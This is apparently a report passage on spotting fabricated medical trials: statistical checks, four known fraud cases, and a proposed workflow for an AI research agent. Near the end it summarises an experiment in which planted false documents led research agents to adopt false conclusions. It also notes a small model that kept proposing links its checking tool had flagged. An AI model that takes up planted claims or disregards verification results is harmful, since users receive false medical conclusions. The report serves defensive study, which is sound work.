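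A mismatch may also mean that the authors used a different test, adjusted for patients' age, or corrected for multiple comparisons. Statcheck, a program for psychology papers, recalculates p-values from printed test statistics and allows for rounding. But it does not recognise corrections for multiple comparisons, so it may flag correct p-values, as Pleunes (2025) explains in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*.

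An exact match between the reported averages and the test results can also be suspicious. Brown and Heathers point out that if an average is impossible, but the printed *t* and p-values are exactly what an online calculator gives for it, the author may have made up the averages and typed them into the calculator.

### Groups that are too similar or too different

John Carlisle, the anaesthetist who led the 2006 review that included Fujii's trials, developed a check on patients' characteristics at the start of a trial. The review included 737 trials, as Carlisle recalls in *Can we trust the data?* (2024), and now carries a retraction notice.

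A randomized trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so the groups' average ages, weights and blood pressures should differ by about as much as chance would produce. Suppose each group has 50 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, which makes the standard error of the difference in average age 2 years. A gap of 6 years or more would occur in about 0.3% of honest trials, and a gap under 0.1 years in about 4%. One match that close is weak evidence of a false trial, but the probability of five unrelated characteristics all matching that closely is 0.04 to the fifth power, or about one in ten million.

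Carlisle calculates a p-value for each characteristic and combines them into one for the whole trial. If several assumptions hold, the combined p-values from honest trials should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 1% below 0.01.

- **Rounding.** If the paper prints ages in whole years, the two averages in this example would look identical in about a fifth of honest trials. Anyone who treated the difference as exactly zero would think the groups impossibly similar. Carlisle uses simulation to deal with imprecise figures and keeps whichever p-value is closest to 0.5.
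- **Correlated variables.** Weight and body mass index rise and fall together. If each has a p-value of 0.02, the chance of both is 0.0004 if they are unrelated but close to 0.02 if they are nearly the same measurement.
- **Labels.** If the authors labelled standard errors as standard deviations, an ordinary gap between groups of 50 would look about seven times as large.
- **Randomisation method.** Some trials deliberately balance the groups for age or sex, which makes them more similar than chance would. Others assign whole clinics or households, which can make the groups less similar.

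The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that when Carlisle applied his method to 5,087 published trials, more than 80 had extreme p-values. According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*, the method exposed fabricated data in papers by Schietroma's group, and the World Health Organization had drawn on those papers in its advice on giving extra oxygen around operations. The papers have since been retracted, and the organisation has revised its advice.

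An extreme result can also have an innocent cause. PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a baseline p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the journal investigated and retracted the paper. Carlisle attributes the p-value to errors, not deceit.

Reviewers can also compare how much patients vary within each group. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 in one group of 50 and 13.5 in the other. The usual F test squares their ratio to get 1.82, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. But this test assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve. Some measurements, such as lengths of hospital stay, are skewed, with many short stays and a few very long ones. If they followed an exponential distribution, a difference this large would appear in roughly 30% of honest trials. Skewed data could therefore explain many of the flags that this test raised in the 95-trial exercise. Even with bell-shaped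 data, running the test on ten separate characteristics would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Checking the row-by-row data

Most false data cannot be detected from the averages. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual participant data for 153 of them.

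| | With row-by-row data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Data he judged false | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Trials he judged fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle called the fatally flawed trials "zombies". He coloured, sorted and plotted the spreadsheet columns to find repeated values and copied blocks. One spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, looked normal until he sorted it by age, height and weight. Another team said that an uncredited medical student had made up their numbers. In three spreadsheets from one group of authors, some of the same patients appeared with different ages, heights or weights.

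He also counted final digits. If a digital monitor recorded the blood pressures of 200 patients, each final digit should appear about 20 times, so 38 sevens would be more than four standard deviations above the expected count. A surplus of zeros would be weaker evidence, because staff who read a dial often round to the nearest ten.

The 44% and 2% come from different kinds of trial, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the data helped. At first Carlisle requested data only from trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal routinely requested it from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers. The early requests covered only 16 trials and hardly affect the 44%, since about 43% of the later trials also had false data. But the choice of countries may have raised that share.

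"False" was also a broad category that included incorrect calculations. The journal published two of these trials after the authors corrected what seemed to be unintentional errors. One editor, Carlisle, made the judgements, and he knew who had written each paper and where. He wonders whether his expectations about certain countries influenced him. But he also knows that he missed some false data, because he sometimes found it only on a second or third reading.

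The audit also shows that the baseline check misses most trials with false data. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data had a baseline p-value below 0.01, so a journal that requested spreadsheets only from trials below that threshold would have missed the other 61. Of all 526 trials, 25 fell below the threshold, compared with about five expected by chance. Carlisle found false data in about half of the 25. The rest may have had no false data, or he may have missed it.

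Some flawed trials were published even after a journal had rejected them. At least 15 of the trials Carlisle considered fatally flawed were later published, mostly in other journals, where an agent could find them.

*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) describes a more structured approach, with 18 checks on row-by-row data and 13 on published information. In a blinded test, a reviewer using the tool correctly rejected all five data sets with known problems and accepted all eight without. Because the test was so small, the tool could still miss up to about half of false trials, or wrongly reject up to about 37% of good ones. Cochrane endorses the tool in its policy on problematic studies, according to its *Spotlight On IPD*.

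Hunter's team also tried the tool on two meta-analyses about newborn babies. Of the 73 trials that supplied data, 57 had at least one possible problem, but most were minor or honest errors that the researchers could resolve. The team excluded only three trials (4%), far below Carlisle's 26%. These trials came from authors who had agreed to share data for a joint analysis, while Carlisle's were new submissions, many from authors he had reason to watch. The true figure for published trials could be between these two percentages or outside them.

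### Should meta-analyses require individual data?

In 2021, Lawrence, Sheldrick and colleagues argued in Nature Medicine that anyone doing a meta-analysis of COVID-19 treatments should request and inspect the row-by-row data from every trial, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 meta studies of ivermectin may be amplifying weak research*. They used ivermectin as their example and would exclude any trial whose researchers did not share this data.

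The proposal fits Carlisle's findings, but privacy, access and the loss of honest trials are reasons against it. Lawrence's team say that early planning and anonymisation can easily protect patients. That is reasonable for new trials, but protecting patients is harder in old trials, whose patients may never have agreed to share their data, and in small trials of rare diseases, where age, sex and hospital may be enough to identify someone.

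Access to data is a bigger obstacle. Most of the 95 Cochrane trials had no public data, and Brown and Heathers got usable answers from fewer than half of the authors they contacted. Bramley (2024) similarly concluded in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, based on a later study of submissions to Anaesthesia, that finding problematic trials often requires individual data, which is often unavailable after publication. Journals have more leverage than reviewers because they can ask for data before deciding whether to publish. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that Anaesthesia requested anonymised data and statistical code for every trial it sent for peer review between June 2023 and February 2024.

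A strict rule would also discard many honest trials. In Hunter's two meta-analyses, 43 of 116 trials did not supply individual data. The team excluded nine of these after checking the published information, whereas the proposed rule would have excluded all 43. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), a reply in Nature Medicine, defends the usual approach.

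The rule could favour a forger. In the first worked example, suppose the teams behind honest trials A and B have lost their records, while whoever fabricated trial D supplies an invented spreadsheet. If nobody spots the invention, the analysis includes only trials C and D, and the risk ratio is 0.65 instead of 0.99. Lawrence's team require inspection as well as sharing, but Carlisle's experience suggests that even a careful expert will miss some fakes.

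Carlisle suggests a milder alternative, repeating a meta-analysis with about a third of its trials removed at random. Leaving out one of the four trials in the worked example gives a risk ratio of 0.69, 0.71, 0.75 or 0.99, depending on which trial is removed. Readers would see that the result is fragile, but not which trial to distrust. Excluding trials only after a check finds serious problems, and counting missing data as a limitation, seems better than either rule. Wilkinson and colleagues have funding to develop INSPECT-IPD, an extension of INSPECT-SR for reviewers who have individual data.

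### Where automated checks go wrong

Once the numbers are in the right places, a program can do all of this arithmetic reliably. The weak point is getting them there.

Pleunes tested this in 2025 with a script that used GPT-4o to read 40 psychology papers, pick out averages suitable for GRIM and match each to a group size. The script flagged 117 averages as impossible, but only 20 of these were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked in the same papers. Their marks were an imperfect standard for judging the script. Most of its false alarms came from treating measurements with decimals as whole numbers. It also raised 13 flags in ten papers that had no averages suitable for GRIM.

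Of the 41 impossible averages that the script missed, 22 were in tables it could not read properly and seven had the wrong group size. The script split each paper into chunks of 1,000 words, so an average and its group size often ended up in different chunks. Pleunes ran this check only with GPT-4o, now an old model, and current models can read a whole paper at once. That should help with tables and group sizes, but it may help less with deciding whether a score is a whole number, which papers often don't report.

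A second script by Pleunes, which recalculated p-values from printed test statistics, was 97% to 99% accurate. The numbers it needed were usually next to each other in one sentence. Medical papers rarely report results that way, so an agent checking trials would more often have to do the harder kind of extraction.

| Check | What code can do reliably | Extraction errors that cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
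| GRIM | Test whether an average or percentage is possible | Using everyone randomised instead of those who answered; missing that a score combines several ratings |
| Recomputed p-value | Calculate the range that rounding allows | Reading a standard error as a standard deviation; assuming the wrong test |
| Carlisle's method | Calculate and combine the baseline p-values | Swapping columns; counting related measurements as separate evidence |
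| Individual data | Find repeated rows, copied blocks and odd digits | Treating two visits by one patient as duplicate patients; reading a missing-value code such as 999 as a measurement |

Even if an agent rarely miscopies a number, the chance of a false alarm adds up over a whole paper. Suppose an agent copies 20 averages from an honest trial with 35 patients per group and has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. A wrong average has about a 65% chance of being impossible for a group of that size, so the agent would raise at least one false alarm in about 23% of such trials.

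The agent could avoid most of these by going back to the paper whenever a number fails and confirming the value, the group size and the type of measurement. It should keep each number as text, so that 3.40 does not turn into 3.4. If the number still fails, the agent should state its assumptions, for example, "This average is impossible if patients gave whole-number scores and all 25 answered."

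## Which checks would have caught the known cases in time?

A check protects a meta-analysis only if reviewers can use it before they publish. In each of the four cases, reviewers pooled the suspect trials before any journal or preprint site had issued a notice about them.

| Trials | Affected review | First published doubts | What exposed the problem | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar, ivermectin | Hill's and Bryant's, mid-2021 | January 2021 (reporting), July 2021 (data) | Copied text, then duplicated patient records | Withdrawn 14 July 2021 |
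| Fujii, granisetron | Cochrane review, July 2006 | April 2000 | Results that were too uniform, then university inquiries | Retractions from 2012 |
| Boldt, starch | Zarychanski's first review, 2009 | 2010 | Implausible results in a later paper, then missing ethics approval | Late 2010 for the later paper; none for the seven starch trials by 2013 |
| Poldermans, beta-blockers | European guideline's analysis, 2009 | 2011 (misconduct) | Hospital inquiry | None for the two pooled trials by 2014 |

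### Elgazzar's data file

Elgazzar's team posted its preprint on 13 November 2020 and added a link to the data on 28 December. Other papers had cited it about 30 times by the time the preprint site withdrew it, according to Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*

Jack Lawrence, a British master's student, became suspicious because the introduction looked copied. Pasting a few phrases into Google was enough to confirm it, according to The Medical Republic's *The watchdogs were asleep on the job*. Somebody had tried to disguise the copying by changing "severe acute respiratory syndrome", which is part of the virus's name, to "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".

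Lawrence then paid $9 to download the data file and guessed its password, which was 1234. He sent the file to Nick Brown, one of the inventors of the GRIM test, who described it on his blog, steamtraen, in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021). Blocks of patients had the same entries in column after column, including the misspelling "coguh". MalaysiaNow (2021) reported that Brown counted at least 79 cloned records. Some copies differed by a single initial or number, which an accidental paste would not explain.

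The groups also differed far too much for a randomised trial. Among patients with mild or moderate illness, 25 on ivermectin and none of the controls had lost their sense of taste. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in ten million trials. The preprint reported four deaths among those controls, but the file contained none. Nearly half of the patients who died did so before 8 June 2020, the trial's reported start date.

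Reviewers could have found all this in time, because the data link had been public for more than five months when the two meta-analyses came out. (Asking the authors for the password would have been more proper than guessing it.)

They could also have found problems without the file. The preprint gave one group's average hospital stay as 18 days, with a range of 9 to 25 and a standard deviation of 8. With that average and range, the standard deviation can't exceed the square root of (18 − 9) × (25 − 18), or about 7.9. That rounds to 8, so the reported figure is barely possible, and only if most patients went home close to day 9 or day 25. Kyle Sheldrick, a Sydney doctor, told Grftr News that other standard deviations in the tables were mathematically impossible.

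Ordinary appraisal worked fairly well on the ivermectin preprint. In January 2021, a briefing from South Africa's health department rated the preprint at high risk of bias because it left out so much detail. Other academics had called the evidence on ivermectin very low certainty before the withdrawal. A reviewer who followed either judgement would not have confidently claimed that the drug saved lives. But the high-risk rating was for poor reporting, which a more careful author could have fixed.

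The preprint site acted within a day of hearing from Lawrence, but journals took longer to warn readers about the reviews that had used the trial. Hill's paper received an expression of concern in August, but the original version still did not link to it when Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) came out. Two favourable reviews in the American Journal of Therapeutics, one of them by Kory's group, did not receive theirs until February 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022).

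### Fujii and the twelve-year wait

Kranke, Apfel and colleagues gave the first public warning about Fujii in April 2000, in a letter titled *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*. They had compared the number of patients who reported headaches in 21 of his granisetron trials and found the numbers too similar to be natural.

If 10% of patients get a headache, two groups of 30 will have the same number of headaches only about 17% of the time, so frequent matches are suspicious. Years later, in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, Carlisle (2012) counted how often the treated and placebo groups had identical rates of a side effect. They matched in 128 of 159 comparisons (81%) in Fujii's trials, and in 12 of 102 (12%) in other researchers' trials.

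The letter had little effect. According to *The Fujii story* (Tramèr, 2013), the journal printed a reply from Fujii that "satisfied nobody" and then dropped the matter. Kranke's team next published a meta-analysis in which granisetron showed a much larger benefit in Fujii's trials than in everyone else's. An accompanying editorial suggested that the patients might simply have had different baseline risks.

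Specialists privately stopped trusting Fujii. Tramèr sat on the panel that met in 2002 to write international guidelines on nausea after surgery. By then Fujii had published almost 70 trials on the subject, with more than 7,200 patients. The panel cited none of them. In the next edition, it also left out ramosetron, a newer drug, because only Fujii had tested it. This kept his data out of the guidelines, but the panel never explained why it had left out his trials, so other reviewers could not learn from the decision.

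Some reviewers did act openly. In 2004, a team studying combinations of anti-nausea drugs repeated its analysis without Fujii's trials, which made up 16 of the 33. The benefit of adding droperidol was no longer statistically significant.

The Cochrane review *Drugs for preventing postoperative nausea and vomiting* (2006) still included 69 of Fujii's papers, six years after Kranke's letter. A retraction lookup would have found nothing. In 2012, two other reviewers still defended pooling 14 of his trials. They argued that no journal had retracted the trials, that the criticism came from a single group, and that consistent results do not prove fraud. The last point is true, but it hardly justifies using the trials without a sensitivity analysis.

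#### How reviewers rated his trials

Two people independently assessed the quality of every trial in the Cochrane review, and Fujii's trials still entered the pooled results. An older review, *Treatment of established postoperative nausea and vomiting* (Kazemi-Kjellberg, Henzi and Tramèr, 2001), scored trials of nausea treatments on randomisation, blinding and dropouts. One of them compared three drugs in groups of 40 after gallbladder surgery and appears to be a Fujii trial that a journal later retracted. It scored 2, while the best trials scored 5. But a Glaxo-sponsored trial with 746 patients also scored 2, so excluding low-scoring trials would have removed both.

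The Cochrane review warned that publication bias made the differences between drugs unreliable, which would have lowered the certainty rating under GRADE. That explanation was probably at least partly wrong. A 2010 editorial by Moore and colleagues showed that the small trials with large benefits came from Fujii, while other researchers' trials were larger and had less impressive results. A GRADE user could therefore have reached a suitably cautious rating without suspecting Fujii. The review also concluded that comparing one anti-nausea drug with another was not a research priority, which gave researchers no encouragement to run the trials that would have exposed the problem.

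Inconsistency between trials was a misleading sign of fabrication, because Fujii's trials agreed with each other better than the genuine ones did. In the comparison of droperidol and granisetron for nausea, Carlisle found that inconsistency (I²) was 0% among Fujii's 16 trials, 24% among the four by other researchers and 51% across all 20.

#### How the case ended

In 2011 Fujii submitted a paper to the Canadian Journal of Anesthesia, whose editors found parts of the data implausible and alerted his department at Toho University. The university could not establish that the study had taken place. Carlisle then published a statistical analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, and a group of 23 journal editors asked Fujii's past and present institutions in April 2012 to check his work. The institutions accepted nine of the 192 papers on the editors' list as authentic, and journals retracted the other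 183.

The investigators of Fujii's papers needed records that no reviewer had. A committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists (2012) collected figures on how many study patients the hospitals had treated, and compared the number of dogs in his animal papers with the number it could trace. The University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that some of the experiments had taken place, but not that Fujii had carried them out as described.

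### Boldt, Poldermans and the limits of reading papers

The case against Boldt began with a 2009 paper on fluids used in heart surgery. Readers noticed that some of the blood measurements varied implausibly little between patients. *Editor's note* (Shafer, 2014) reports that the journal retracted the paper in late 2010 because the study had no ethics approval, and that a hospital inquiry later found that it was fabricated. In 2011 the same journal retracted 22 more of his papers over missing approval. Tramèr puts the total across journals that year at 88.

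Missing approval is easier to prove than fabrication, which probably explains why it came first. It is also a different offence. In a retraction notice for a paper by Boldt, Suttner and colleagues (2011), the editors wrote that the false claim of approval did not make the results fraudulent. Reviewers couldn't have checked for approval, because Boldt had misrepresented it and only the authorities could look for the record.

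Zarychanski's team pooled Joachim Boldt's seven older starch trials in a 2009 review, before the first retraction, and left them out of a 2013 review. Checking the author's history therefore worked only for the second review. This check also depends on journals retracting every paper that needs it. In *An analysis of retractions of papers*, McHugh and Yentis (2019) looked at the work of Boldt, Fujii and a third anaesthetist, Scott Reuben. Journals had retracted 94% of the papers that required retraction, so some were still unretracted years after the inquiries.

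Outsiders had even less to find in Poldermans's case. The Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed him in November 2011 and published a fuller report the next year. Its investigators could compare his papers with hospital records. The 2009 European guideline panel had no such access and no inquiry to consult.

Readers could see that the first DECREASE trial was small, stopped early and had no placebo. These were good reasons to doubt the size of the benefit, but an honest team could have run the trial the same way.

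### Six checks on four cases

In the next table, "caught" means reviewers could have used the check before the affected review came out, and it would have given them a specific reason to question these trials. "Unknown" means there isn't enough evidence to tell.

| Check | Elgazzar, mid-2021 | Fujii, 2006 | Boldt, 2009 | DECREASE, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction lookup | **Missed:** the withdrawal came just after the reviews | **Missed:** no retractions until 2012 | **Missed:** his first retraction came in 2010 | **Missed:** the inquiry came in 2011 |
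| Risk of bias | **Caught:** rated high risk in January 2021, for poor reporting | **Missed:** two assessors checked quality and the review pooled the trials | **Unknown:** the rating depends on how each old paper described its methods | **Unknown:** no placebo, but deaths are hard to misjudge |
| GRADE | **Missed:** low certainty overall, with nothing to single out this trial | **Missed:** reviewers suspected publication bias | **Missed:** the trials were too small to disturb the pooled result | **Missed:** the effect on deaths would have looked uncertain, with no cause given |
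| Registration and ethics | **Caught:** registered after the results were online | **Missed:** most trials predate routine registration | **Missed:** the trials predate registration, and outsiders could not verify approval | **Missed:** the first trial predates registration, and the consent problems emerged only in the inquiry |
| Summary numbers | **Caught:** impossible standard deviations | **Caught:** side effects too uniform, as Kranke had shown | **Unknown:** readers found odd numbers in a later paper, not in these seven | **Unknown:** the inquiry relied on hospital records |
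| Individual data | **Caught:** cloned patients in a file anyone could buy | **Unknown:** reviewers had no data to inspect | **Unknown:** reviewers had no data to inspect | **Unknown:** only the hospital had the records |

Some of these marks are generous. For example, late registration counts as a catch for Elgazzar, although about half of the 95 Cochrane trials would have failed the same check.

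The retraction lookup caught none of the cases in time, but only because the test ends when the affected review is published. It would have helped later reviewers, such as Cruciani's team, which submitted its ivermectin review after the withdrawal.

GRADE also has no catches, although it would have produced safer wording for ivermectin and beta-blockers.

Checking the reported numbers has the best record of any check that needs only published papers. But the evidence against Fujii came from comparing many of his trials. No single headache count was strange, so a reviewer who tested each paper separately could have passed them all. INSPECT-SR has reviewers check for notices on a team's other studies, but not for results that are too similar across the team's studies.

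The easiest way to catch Fujii would have been to search for published criticism, a check that isn't in the table. Kranke's letter, with Fujii's name in the title, appeared in a leading anaesthesia journal six years before the Cochrane review. A program that checks only for retractions and expressions of concern would miss the letter because it isn't a formal notice.

### How many of the flagged trials would be genuine?

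The table makes the checks look better than they are, because it includes only cases that somebody exposed. Elgazzar's team posted a file full of copied rows, and Fujii published so many trials that the pattern became visible. Someone who invents a single trial with believable variation leaves neither clue.

The checks also flag honest trials, and how often this matters depends on how common false trials are. Let *p* be the share of trials that are false, *s* the share of false trials that a check flags, and *f* the share of genuine trials that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged trials that are genuine is

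$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + ps}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trials are false, and a check flags 80% of the false trials and 10% of the genuine ones. It would flag 40 false trials and 95 genuine ones, so 95 of the 135 flagged trials, or 70%, would be genuine. This percentage changes a lot with the assumed share of false trials.

| Assumed share of false trials | False trials flagged | Genuine trials flagged | Share of flagged trials that are genuine |
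|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 27% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the 4% that Hunter's team excluded and Carlisle's 26% both came from unusual samples. The 80% and 10% are invented, because no trustworthiness tool has well-established error rates.

In a survey of 5,087 published trials, Carlisle's baseline check used a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and flagged 8 of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted. Seven of those 8 were by Fujii. The check also flagged 82 of the 5,015 other trials. It therefore missed about nine in ten of the retracted trials, and even at this very strict threshold, most of the trials it flagged had not been retracted.

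He also looked for authors with at least two trials beyond a looser threshold of 1 in 100. This picked out Boldt, Fujii and Scott Reuben, who all had retracted trials by then, and 21 authors whose flagged trials had not been retracted. With hindsight, the method seems to have found two of the four researchers in this comparison. Someone using it without hindsight would have had 24 names and could not have told from the p-values alone which belonged to fabricators. Some of the 21 may also have invented data, and others may have an innocent explanation.

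A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the illustration with 5% false trials, suppose reviewers apply another check with the same error rates to the 135 flagged trials and act only on those that fail both. They would act on 32 false trials and about 10 genuine ones, so the genuine share of flagged trials would fall from 70% to 23%. However, they would miss 18 of the 50 false trials instead of 10.

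This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. An honest but careless team may register late, miscopy a table and lose track of patients, and so fail several checks at once. Two tests of the same table are especially likely to fail together, because one typing error can trigger both. Comparing the table with something the authors did not write, such as a registry's dated record or a hospital's patient numbers, gives more independent evidence.

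## How could an AI research agent carry out these checks?

An AI research agent could attempt nearly all of these checks, but the timing matters because a typical agent reads dozens of pages, takes notes and writes its report from the notes. If a false claim gets into the notes unchecked, the agent may rely on it for the rest of the run. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by planting false documents among agents' sources.

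### What a planted document does

The MisKnow-Agent software took 100 research tasks from a public benchmark and generated a false conclusion for each. People checked that the conclusions were false. The software then wrote documents supporting these conclusions, in several styles and under the names of institutions of varying prestige.

The team inserted these documents into the sources used by two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run on three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

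| Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No planted document | 0% |
| One planted document | 54.7% |
| Three, styled as papers | 61.0% |
| Three, styled as blogs | 53.0% |
| Three, styled as news articles | 44.0% |
| Three, styled as social media posts | 37.5% |
| Documents appear before research starts | 40.5% |
| Documents appear during research | 44.2% |
| Documents appear just before writing | 85.5% |

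A single document produced most of the effect. Adding up to four more raised average adoption by only a few points, and a document's rank in the search results made almost no difference. Adoption was higher for papers from high-status institutions (61.0%) than for those from low-status ones (46.2%). A fabricated trial in a respected journal combines the most persuasive format with the most persuasive kind of source.

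Timing may have this effect because an agent that reads a false document early might later find sources that contradict it, but one that reads it just before writing has already finished its research.

Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% of those with three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents as local files, which an agent may trust more than a search result. They did not test any agents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

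Five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had each classed all of these documents as misleading when asked directly. The team kept only documents that all five had rejected, so this doesn't show how often a model would miss a false document. But it does show that the agents adopted claims that their own models could have identified as false.

The team tried two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports when it had neither. Prompting the agent to verify its evidence lowered the rate to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report lowered it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences the rate was 15% to 62%, and the weakest model did slightly worse than with either defence alone.

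The second agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in research agents generally. A reviewing agent often shares the writer's evidence, so it checks whether the report is consistent with that evidence and misses errors introduced before the report was written.

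These results support having the agent check each source as a separate task when it finds it, before adding anything from it to the notes. The check should use records that the source's author didn't write, such as a retraction database or a trial registry. When writing, the agent should use only sources that have passed this check, including any it finds late. A final review is still useful, but it comes too late to be the main safeguard.

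An entry check would probably catch fewer fabricated trials than planted documents. A web search could refute the claims in the planted documents, whereas a fabricated trial may have a journal page, a registration number and hundreds of citations.

### A workflow in nine steps

The workflow below puts the checks in order and divides the work. "Code" includes automatic lookups in databases. Nobody has tested this exact sequence.

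| Step | Code | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | Saves and dates the protocol | Drafts the eligibility rules and outcomes | Approves them and sets the smallest difference that matters |
| 2. Search and select | Runs and logs every query, removes duplicates | Suggests search terms, gives a reason for each exclusion | Settles borderline cases |
| 3. Check each paper at entry | Looks up notices and registration, including for trials inside a meta-analysis | Reads any notice | Not needed |
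| 4. Copy the numbers | Compares repeated extractions, stores each number with its passage | Extracts the numbers several times | Settles mismatches |
| 5. Screen for trustworthiness | Runs the arithmetic checks, finds which trials the answer depends on | Judges plausibility, searches for published criticism | Decides whether concerns are serious |
| 6. Rate risk of bias | Applies the rules of RoB 2 | Answers the signalling questions, with quotations | Checks a sample |
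| 7. Pool | Calculates results with and without doubtful trials | Not needed | Not needed |
| 8. Grade certainty | Compares the interval with the threshold, sets the wording | Judges indirectness and reasons for conflicting results | Reviews each downgrade |
| 9. Report | Inserts the numbers and warnings | Writes the text around them | Signs off |

In step 1, the agent can change its plan as it reads, but it has to log each change. Otherwise it could adjust the eligibility rules to suit the results it has already seen.

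Step 5 departs from the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues, who recommend that two people screen every eligible trial. The agent runs the quick checks on every trial and the slower ones, such as comparing recruitment with a hospital's patient numbers, on the trials that could change the answer. People then look only at the trials the agent flags. This saves time but relies on the agent to flag the right trials.

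Code should also remove any source that fails a lookup. In the link-checking experiment by Rao and colleagues, a small model, GPT-5 Nano, called the checking tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Forty-eight invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Larger models did much better, but removal by code doesn't depend on the model acting on the tool's results.

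Many users have no reviewer to fill in the last column. In that case, the agent should leave those decisions open and show the user how the answer depends on them.

### One trial from search to report

Suppose a user asks whether the treatment in the first worked example prevents deaths. Three genuine trials (A, B and C) found no effect, and a fourth (D) is fabricated. The user sets 10 deaths per 1,000 patients as the smallest difference that matters.

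The agent's search finds all four trials and a published meta-analysis that pools them into a risk ratio of 0.78. An ordinary agent might stop here and report that the treatment cuts deaths by 22%.

**Entry.** The lookup finds no notice about the meta-analysis or any of its trials. The registry shows that trial D was registered three months after the first patient supposedly joined.

**Numbers.** Trial D's main table lists 30 deaths among 300 treated patients and 74 among 300 on placebo, which give the risk ratio of 0.41 and standard error of 0.20 used earlier. But the text gives the placebo death rate as 24.9%, which is impossible with 300 patients, since 74 deaths would be 24.7% and 75 would be 25.0%. In many trials, a few patients with missing data could explain the mismatch, but trial D reports complete follow-up, so a typing error is the most likely innocent explanation.

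**Trustworthiness.** Code repeats the pooling, leaving out one trial at a time. The apparent benefit disappears only when trial D is left out, so the agent gives that trial the full screen. It searches for critical letters and comments, looks up the author's other papers, and compares the trial's recruitment with the hospital's patient numbers. If it finds nothing more, it suggests a rating of "some concerns" based on the late registration, the impossible percentage and the lack of dropouts. Suppose a person agrees with that rating.

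**Bias.** Trial D again gets a low risk-of-bias rating, so the agent adds the condition "if the trial took place as described" and doesn't limit the analysis to low-risk trials.

**Pooling and grading.** If 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients die, the results are as follows.

| | With trial D | Without trial D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 0.99 (0.78 to 1.27) |
| Deaths per 1,000 | 22 fewer (37 fewer to 4 fewer) | 1 fewer (22 fewer to 27 more) |
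| Reasons to rate down | Inconsistency, imprecision | Imprecision, two levels |
| Certainty | Low | Low |
| Standard wording | May reduce deaths | May make little or no difference |

The certainty rating is the same in both columns, so a reader who saw only the rating wouldn't know that the conclusion depends on one doubtful trial. The report has to say so:

> Four trials measured deaths, and whether they show a clear benefit depends on one of them. Together, the other three found no clear effect (risk ratio 0.99, 0.78 to 1.27). The fourth reported a 59% lower risk, but its author registered it late and one of its percentages is impossible. Including it lowers the risk ratio to 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96). Certainty is low with or without it. A search on 5 December 2026 found no retraction notices.

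A reviewer with more time could ask the author for the row-by-row data, and exclude trial D if the reply made the doubts serious.

### Trials the agent misses or can't read

The example assumes that the agent found all four trials. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how many relevant papers agents find, using 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. They gave seven deep research agents the topic of each survey and compared the papers the agents returned with those cited by the experts who wrote the survey. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the cited papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%, but these agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise.

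The problem is probably smaller for medical questions than these figures imply. Experts cite many papers in a survey for background, while a meta-analysis needs only the trials that fit its rules. *PARIS* cites a test of TrialMind, a system built to search the clinical literature, which found 71% to 83% of the studies in 100 published reviews. An agent should therefore search medical databases directly rather than rely on a general web search.

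An agent may find a trial but be unable to read its full text. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses and 140,585 related articles. Only 57% of those articles had full text in PubMed Central, the main free archive of medical papers. With only an abstract, an agent can look up a trial's notices and registration, but it can't properly rate bias or check most of the numbers.

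Dropping trials that the agent can't read in full can make the answer worse. If honest trials A and C were behind paywalls and the agent left them out, pooling trials B and D would give a risk ratio of 0.56 (interval 0.41 to 0.75), and the fabricated trial would have 61% of the weight. Abstracts often contain enough numbers for pooling, so the agent should keep such trials in the analysis where it can and say that it has not appraised them.

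### Citations that don't support the claim

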